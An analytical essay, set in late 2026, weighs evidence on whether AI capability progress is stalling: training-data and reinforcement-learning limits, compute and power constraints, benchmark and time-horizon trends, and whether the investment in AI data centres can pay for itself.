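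Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, could add to the supply of training data. For example, a model might write a hundred solutions to a programming problem, and a program could test them and add the correct ones to the training data. Reinforcement learning also produces training data as the model works. Both methods need a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. That is easy for code and much of mathematics, but hard for a judgement about history or a negotiating strategy, where a model could end up training on its own mistakes.

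The period in which training data was projected to run out has begun, yet OpenAI's figures show pretraining speeding up. This is only partial evidence against an early data crisis, because OpenAI measured prediction of code, the easiest kind of text to generate and check. A shortage of good human writing would probably appear first in other subjects.

### Can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning keep going?

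The case for a plateau is much stronger if reasoning kept progress going in 2024 and 2025 but is now also near its limits. Ord has argued in detail that reasoning is near its limits.

Ord first argues, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model what it should have predicted, which provides about three bits of information per token through most of training. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right, which provides at most one bit. On tasks that take a person hours, it may write a million tokens before finding out. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning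 provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

Ord acknowledges that information varies in usefulness. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on a web forum, and developers can give partial credit for partly correct answers. Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining improved models at thousands of tasks nobody had specifically targeted, while reinforcement learning may mostly improve them at the tasks developers choose to train.

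Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is that reinforcement learning takes far more compute than longer reasoning to produce the same gain. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute.

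Developers could afford such increases because they started with very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total training bill. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought that other companies were not far behind. In October 2025, he concluded that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Companies could still let models reason for longer, but they would pay for the extra compute every time someone used the model.

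Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how long high inference costs last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. This helps customers who want today's abilities more cheaply. It helps less with building a more capable model, because the company developing it pays the high price first.

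Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord was estimating slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison Epoch cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

Results since then partly support both sides. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the most capable open-weight models. Methods other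 than pretraining have evidently improved models a great deal, but neither comparison shows how much more they can improve them.

Ord's forecast is also milder than his titles suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing only in 2027 or later. He thought the boost from adding compute might become about half as important as it had been since 2020, and allowed that a new method might take over. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't refute his forecast. He also guessed that companies would return to pretraining to get what they could from it, as OpenAI appears to have done. The gains look larger than he expected, unless he is right about the measurement.

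### Do language models lack something essential?

Some critics think that cost is not the only obstacle. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. The model can use notes or earlier parts of a conversation, but after a month of office work it hasn't learned the job as a new employee would. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Critics also doubt that language models generalise reliably to situations unlike those in their training. Expert systems failed in a similar way when a case fell outside their rules. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

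No amount of progress can refute an argument like this, because a critic can always say that the essential ability is still missing, so specific predictions are a fairer test. By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 right. Two of those he counts as correct were reasonably definite. He predicted that nobody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and, in his original wording, that no system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

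Other items on Marcus's list, such as "the economics look dubious", depend on who is judging. Predicting that something dramatic won't happen within a year is also fairly safe, even for someone who is wrong about the longer term. Marcus was right to reject the boldest claims about 2025, including Elon Musk's, but his correct predictions are weak evidence that the method has reached a limit.

His scepticism about agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, was well founded at the time. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website, and observes that coding agents had no equivalent in other kinds of work.

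For 2026, Marcus predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of "the peak bubble". He allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still rapidly increasing their spending on compute in late 2026, so he was at least early. He also wrote that many people would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns, but OpenAI's pretraining began improving faster soon afterward. His prediction that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027 is harder to score. PC Gamer mentions claims of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but people don't agree on a test for it.

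In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models only appear to think, because they fail when a puzzle gets long enough. But the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before failing. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models had made mistakes in carrying out the plan, and that larger models and longer reasoning reduce such mistakes. The failures therefore came at least partly from a high error rate rather than a missing ability.

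The lack of continual learning is harder to dismiss, because a model that makes fewer errors per step still won't remember what it did last month. Developers can work around this by giving models written records and retraining them often, which may be enough for jobs whose important knowledge can be written down. If these workarounds aren't enough, models could keep getting better at well-defined tasks but remain poor substitutes for experienced staff, and standard tests might not show this.

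### Chips, power and memory

Even a method with no inherent limits needs computers to run on. So far the supply of computers has grown very fast. In late 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to a study for Epoch (Lee 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

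A single training run also uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide sales of AI chips through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra did the work of five H100s, together they would equal about 2.5% of that total. A developer could train a much larger model if it moved chips from other work, such as running experiments and serving customers.

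The tighter limit is on how long the leading developers can keep increasing their compute faster than chip production grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold annually and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI explains that both have managed this because other organisations still hold a lot of the world's AI compute. Once the top developers have a much larger share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic alone would be spending that much in a little over two years.

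Developers have also increased training compute by making each run longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. That can't continue indefinitely, because a company that trains for too long finishes with a model built on outdated chips and methods. Epoch thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 as a result, unless developers add chips faster.

Limits on electricity supply imply a similar date. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably each end 2026 with about 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing hardware, and that capacity has been roughly tripling every year. Three more years at that rate would bring each company to around 95 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. No company is likely to get that much power by the end of 2029.

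Memory limits the size of models that companies can offer at a reasonable speed. To produce each token, chips have to read the parts of the model in use and a stored record of the conversation. This limit has been easing. Nvidia's GB200 chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory, while the Rubin chips of 2026 take about 13, even though they hold 50% more data.

The growth in compute therefore seems likely to slow before 2030. This is the most predictable of the technical problems, but a plateau would also require algorithms to stop improving. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the rate Ord cites, effective compute would still triple each year, compared with twelvefold growth when both improve.

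## What do measurements of AI capability show?

If text, training methods or electricity were already limiting AI progress, test results should show it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score successive models. If progress stalled, the best models' scores would stop rising. But scores also stop rising when models already get nearly every question right, so flat scores don't necessarily mean that models have stopped improving.

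### How a plateau would look

Test designers often assume that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b-θ)). Suppose a developer's models start two units below the difficulty of a benchmark's questions and gain two units of ability every year. Their yearly scores will be 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Ability grows as much in the last year as in the first, but the score rises by less than two points instead of 38. Someone who saw only the last three scores could wrongly conclude that progress was ending.

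Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a model's underlying ability from its scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index rose by 20 points in about fourteen months and by 16 in the next thirteen. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but neither increase looks like a plateau.

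On an index like this, a plateau would appear as a long period in which no new model clearly beat the old ones. How long that period must be is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. In early 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, an observer could easily have mistaken GPT-4's long lead for a plateau.

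### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon, the latter on a logarithmic scale so that regular doubling appears as a straight line. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code under tight restrictions. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' equations, y is ability, t is time and the other letters are constants.

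| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| **Single line** | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| **Reasoning split** | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, a change of pace or both |
| **Line with a possible break** | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | At most one change of pace |
| **Log-augmented line** | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
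| **Quadratic** | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| **Power law** | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| **Exponential** | y = a + be^(ct) | Acceleration that itself speeds up |
| **Hyperbolic** | y = a + b/(t₀ - t) | Infinite ability at date t₀ |

A curve with more constants will usually fit past data more closely, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier results and measured how far its predictions were from the results of the next six months. It then added one more result to the earlier set and repeated the test. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

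Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best across the measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't give a precise growth rate. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time.

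Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted them best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't been training for these conditions. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change of pace reliably.

Epoch cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

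Another limit of the study is that it did not test whether ability was approaching a ceiling. Epoch was asking whether progress had accelerated, and none of the study's eight curves levels off. Two of them allow a change of pace and could have shown a slowdown, but one of those two showed a speed-up instead.

### How long a task can models finish?

This inquiry began by defining a stall in terms of METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results of roughly the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as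 tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success on tasks as long as its horizon and, if β is 1, an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than a model's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

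The earlier doubling time of about seven months came from METR's data for 2019 to early 2025. METR published an update on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

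A working week is about ten times the four hours at which the horizon levels off in Hobbs and colleagues' Progress Stalls scenario, and longer than the two-day tasks in their milder Progress Slows scenario. A forecast of a plateau starting in 2025 has therefore already failed on this measure, unless METR's estimate is ten times too high.

METR's estimates could be wrong by quite a lot. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had earlier reported that only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours had human times that were measured rather than estimated. The November update adds longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder.

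A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it applies less to the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already longer than thirty minutes.

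The tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in most jobs. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. A one-week horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an engineer for a week.

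### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release, but METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding nineteen months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

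That figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

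Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would be particularly useful for judging whether a plateau is near. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum.

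Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data on released models alone could show one large jump, when the first Mythos model arrived, and no lasting change in the pace of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, replots METR's figures as a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

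Which of these readings is right matters a great deal to people who expect AI to automate its own development, but less for judging the stagnation hypothesis. Even METR's lowest estimate shows slightly faster progress than in 2024 and 2025, when progress was already fast.

### Freelance work and unsolved mathematics

Programs can score most of the tasks in the Epoch and METR studies. The Remote Labor Index is a useful check on those studies because people grade the work, much of which has no single right answer. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety built the index from real freelance projects (240, according to The Decoder) in fields such as software, architecture, design and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The graders compare a model's result on each project with a professional's, and the model's score is the share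 of projects on which its work is at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, which fitted the sceptics' view of agents well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, tested in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects if Anthropic used the full set, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

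Some of the increase may have come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolding in its mid-2026 tests than in its earlier ones. The 41.3% is also Anthropic's figure for its own model, and even that model's work fell short of the professional's on nearly three projects in five. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and few developers could have trained their models for this work by checking answers automatically.

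Unsolved mathematics problems are a useful test of AI because their answers can't have leaked into training data, as answers to benchmark questions can. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all the agents ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

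A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the more general form of the hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

These results contradict the claim that language models had peaked in 2025, at least in mathematics. They don't show how far the progress extends beyond mathematics, because a proof is about as checkable as an answer can be. The models also used an enormous amount of compute, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user gets from one attempt.

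### Where models still do badly

Kelly and colleagues at Google instead wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

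The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but got all sixteen attempts at a question right only 85.8% of the time on average. If mistakes had been random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got sixteen in a row right about 61% of the time. The mistakes instead clustered on particular questions. About half of the shortfall across all the models came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so retrying won't fix those mistakes.

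Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its sixteen-in-a-row score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only three on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily. If progress depended entirely on longer reasoning, visual ability could stall while mathematical ability kept improving.

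There is little sign of such a stall yet. Fable 5.1 gave the sixteen correct answers on 30.5% of the vision groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so on 62.4%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models score lower on the exam than they would on a random selection of easy questions. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the top models' single-attempt scores on the whole exam, and nobody tested whether people could get sixteen in a row.

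OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

A 46% success rate on such tasks implies a horizon of perhaps three hours in OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even bigger gap at an 80% success rate, where extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

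Naam has a good case against reading METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in a workplace, but his argument for stagnation is weaker, since the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months. That share also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents, and it will understate progress if they assign harder ones as the agents improve.

The gap is widest on tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its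 employees.

Epoch has also tested whether language models can learn on the job, which critics say they can't. It had models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and as of July 2026 had found little evidence that they improved with experience. Most of these results come from a single point in time, so they show that scores are low but not whether they are rising. If scores on judgement and learning are still this low in 2028, the case for a partial plateau will be much stronger.

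### Could a plateau still be close?

No measure of AI has units as regular as degrees of temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that without such units nobody can show that AI is improving exponentially or that it is stalling. He is right that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, but we can rule out a plateau so far without regular units. Newer models keep completing projects, proofs and long tasks that the best models of 2025 could not, which is an improvement on any scale.

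The same data can't exclude a plateau that starts next year. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve, which climbs exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. If a working week were a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon would now be doubling every 4.0 months instead of 3.6, a difference far too small for METR to detect. The horizon would then reach half its ceiling in about eleven months and 90% in just under two years. METR has seen no slowing and warns that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

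Understanding what drives progress is therefore more useful for forecasting than the trend lines. Compute growth will probably slow before 2030, but AI's own contribution to research could offset that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic required researchers to work as if they were about ten times faster. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence. She also points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

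In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the speed-up at Anthropic disproves the strongest claims that research can't go faster without more compute for experiments. He still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will slow research later. If it does, the first sign will probably be a longer doubling time on tasks that take weeks, the tasks METR finds hardest to measure.

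## Can the investment pay for itself?

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, the companies paying for it could lose money. Most of the spending comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Google's owner Alphabet, and Facebook's owner Meta. Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that, as of October, these four companies' capital expenditure plans for 2026 totaled $720–740 billion, slightly less than the "more than $740 billion" that Global Rift reported. Their capital expenditure between July and September was just over $210 billion, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

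Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The free cash flow figures below come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese review of the October results. The companies define the measure slightly differently, so the total is approximate.

| | Planned for 2026 | Spent, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
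| **Alphabet** | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| **Microsoft** | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| **Meta** | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| **All four** | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion | −$26.1 billion |

Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier. Some of the quarter's figures were unusual. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought parts for AI chips that it will sell to other companies. Microsoft's figures looked better because its suppliers were late finishing data centres, so it spent less than the $50 billion-plus it had forecast, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026).

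A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. In the quarter when Amazon's spending exceeded its cash from operations by $33.5 billion, it had its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). A company that buys $6 billion of servers pays for them straight away, but if it expects them to last six years, it subtracts only $1 billion a year from its profit, a charge called depreciation. Profits therefore look much healthier than cash flow during a building boom. The credit rating agency S&P expects the four companies, together with Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

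### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its share offering. Rijo notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) that the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Over the first nine months of the year, its operating loss was $1.26 billion, about 4% of revenue.

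Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year alone. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, those shares are worth more, so the company has to record a bigger liability and a loss, even though it has paid nobody anything. For example, if an investor lends $1 billion and the company's value then triples, the shares are worth about $3 billion and the company records a loss of about $2 billion.

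Ehsan writes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) that the same kind of charge made up $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. These charges reflect a cost to existing shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. But they use no cash, and they don't measure whether selling AI is profitable.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. This is a bit generous, since Anthropic also paid its staff $2.2 billion in shares in the same period. Its operating results suggest it is close to breaking even. These results are also hard to predict. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit for the quarter in which Anthropic went back to an operating loss.

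OpenAI is much further from breaking even. In the third quarter its revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, Dina reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter.

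Both companies also publish annualised revenue, or "run rate", but the quarterly results are a safer basis for calculations. The run rates are higher than the quarterly results imply. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12. This gave $81 billion at the end of October, while four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion for September. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), that was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

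### Counting each dollar once

The three biggest cloud businesses had about $110 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took in $46.0 billion, 39% more than a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion, up 48%, and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, up 103%. Much of this was for ordinary storage and computing, so the growth gives a better idea of what AI adds. Together the three took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. Some of that growth had nothing to do with AI, but the figure also leaves out AI services that customers were already buying in 2025.

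At the same yearly rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $108 billion of revenue. Adding this to the cloud growth gives $265 billion, which is too high because it counts some spending twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 to run the models, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the bank has spent only $100 on AI.

Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from investors in AI companies rather than from AI's customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examines a year in which OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. OpenAI paid almost half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, so Microsoft probably received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Investors, including Microsoft, made up the difference between OpenAI's revenue and its costs. Ehsan points out that Amazon and Alphabet also get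 back some of the money they invest in Anthropic as cloud spending, so it's hard to tell how much of that spending would happen without the investment.

Correcting for this takes some guesswork. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. If OpenAI still pays about half its costs to cloud companies, that is another $42 billion. Subtracting both leaves about $183 billion. This subtracts too much, because some of this spending goes to other suppliers and some was already in the cloud companies' 2025 revenue. About $200 billion a year is a reasonable estimate of what customers pay for AI, though it could easily be wrong by $50 billion either way.

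It also leaves out AI that companies use in their own products. Meta mostly uses AI to make its advertising more effective, and its quarterly revenue grew 26% in a year, to $64.6 billion. If AI caused even 25% of that growth, it added about $13 billion a year to Meta's revenue.

### The payback sum

The revenue needed to pay for one year's spending works like the repayments on a mortgage:

yearly revenue needed = C × r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ m

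C is the amount spent, r is the yearly return investors require, n is the number of years the equipment stays useful, and m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. Suppose C is $740 billion, the top of the four companies' plans, and r is 10%. If the equipment lasts six years, r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) is about 0.23, so the companies need $170 billion a year after running costs. If m is 0.6, they need revenue of $283 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only four years, they need revenue of $389 billion a year.

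That covers only 2026 spending. If the companies spend the same amount in 2027, they will need another $283 billion a year to pay for that equipment, and each further year of spending will add the same amount until they start retiring the oldest equipment.

| Years of spending $740 billion | Revenue needed if equipment lasts 6 years | Revenue needed if it lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | $283 billion | $389 billion |
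| **2** | $566 billion | $778 billion |
| **4** | $1.13 trillion | $1.56 trillion |
| **6 or more** | $1.70 trillion | $1.56 trillion |

The four-year column stops rising sooner because the companies would never have more than four years' worth of working equipment. They would have a third less computing to sell but would need almost as much revenue from it.

Revenue would have to grow by about 43% a year for six years to get from about $200 billion now to $1.70 trillion, which is roughly twice Amazon's total yearly sales today. That growth rate would be a sharp slowdown for AI, as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown more than fivefold in the past year, but it would still be extraordinary for an industry this size to sustain it until 2032. Spending is also rising. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and if they stayed at that level,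 they would eventually need $2.3 trillion a year in revenue.

The first of three assumptions to examine is that all the money goes on AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, other semiconductors and satellites. AWS accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. If three quarters of the four companies' spending is for AI, one year's spending needs $212 billion of AI revenue instead of $283 billion.

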